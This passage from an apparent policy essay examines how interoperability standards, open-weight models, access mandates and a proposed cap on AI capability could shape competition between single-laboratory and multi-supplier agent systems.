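Standard interfaces would lower the cost of connecting agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse if deployment remains expensive, and to grow very quickly if standards such as the Model Context Protocol make integration almost free. That growth would help separate suppliers sell more, but their revenue could still fall because the same standards would make specialists easier to replace.

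Better open-weight workers would help more, because they would make a pool cheaper and less dependent on rivals. If open models trailed the frontier by weeks instead of months, leading laboratories would have much less time to recover their training costs, and an orchestrator using only open models could come close to the frontier. Interconnects expects open models to gain a growing share of repetitive automation in any case. But the supply of open models is not guaranteed, because someone has to pay to train models that others can run for free. Governments could also interfere, though Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

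Mandates could change the outcome more directly, but if separate suppliers won only because of them, that would not show that distributed systems can compete without help. Nobody has measured how such rules would affect this market, so claims about their likely effects are inferences.

An interoperability duty might require laboratories to sell model access to competitors on the same terms as to other customers, and to allow blending. This would probably remove the greatest danger to orchestrators, losing the best workers. It would not by itself lower the price of those workers or give anyone access to unreleased models. It would also be hard to enforce, because a laboratory could comply formally while designing an interface that suits only its own products. Nottingham, who writes about internet standards, suggests that understanding the economics Baldwin and Clark describe could help regulators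 judge such designs, even without the company's full cooperation.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. One suggested measure was how well a model predicts text. If such a limit applied to individual models, it would probably favor teams of agents, because developers could still improve a system by adding agents or training a better orchestrator. Open-weight models would also have time to reach the limit, at least until laboratories raised it.

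But a limit of this kind would not necessarily favor separate suppliers. One laboratory could run a thousand copies of a model just below the limit and train them to work together. If the limit covered whole systems, companies could not avoid it by combining models. A regulator would then have to decide who is responsible when several companies' agents exceed it together.
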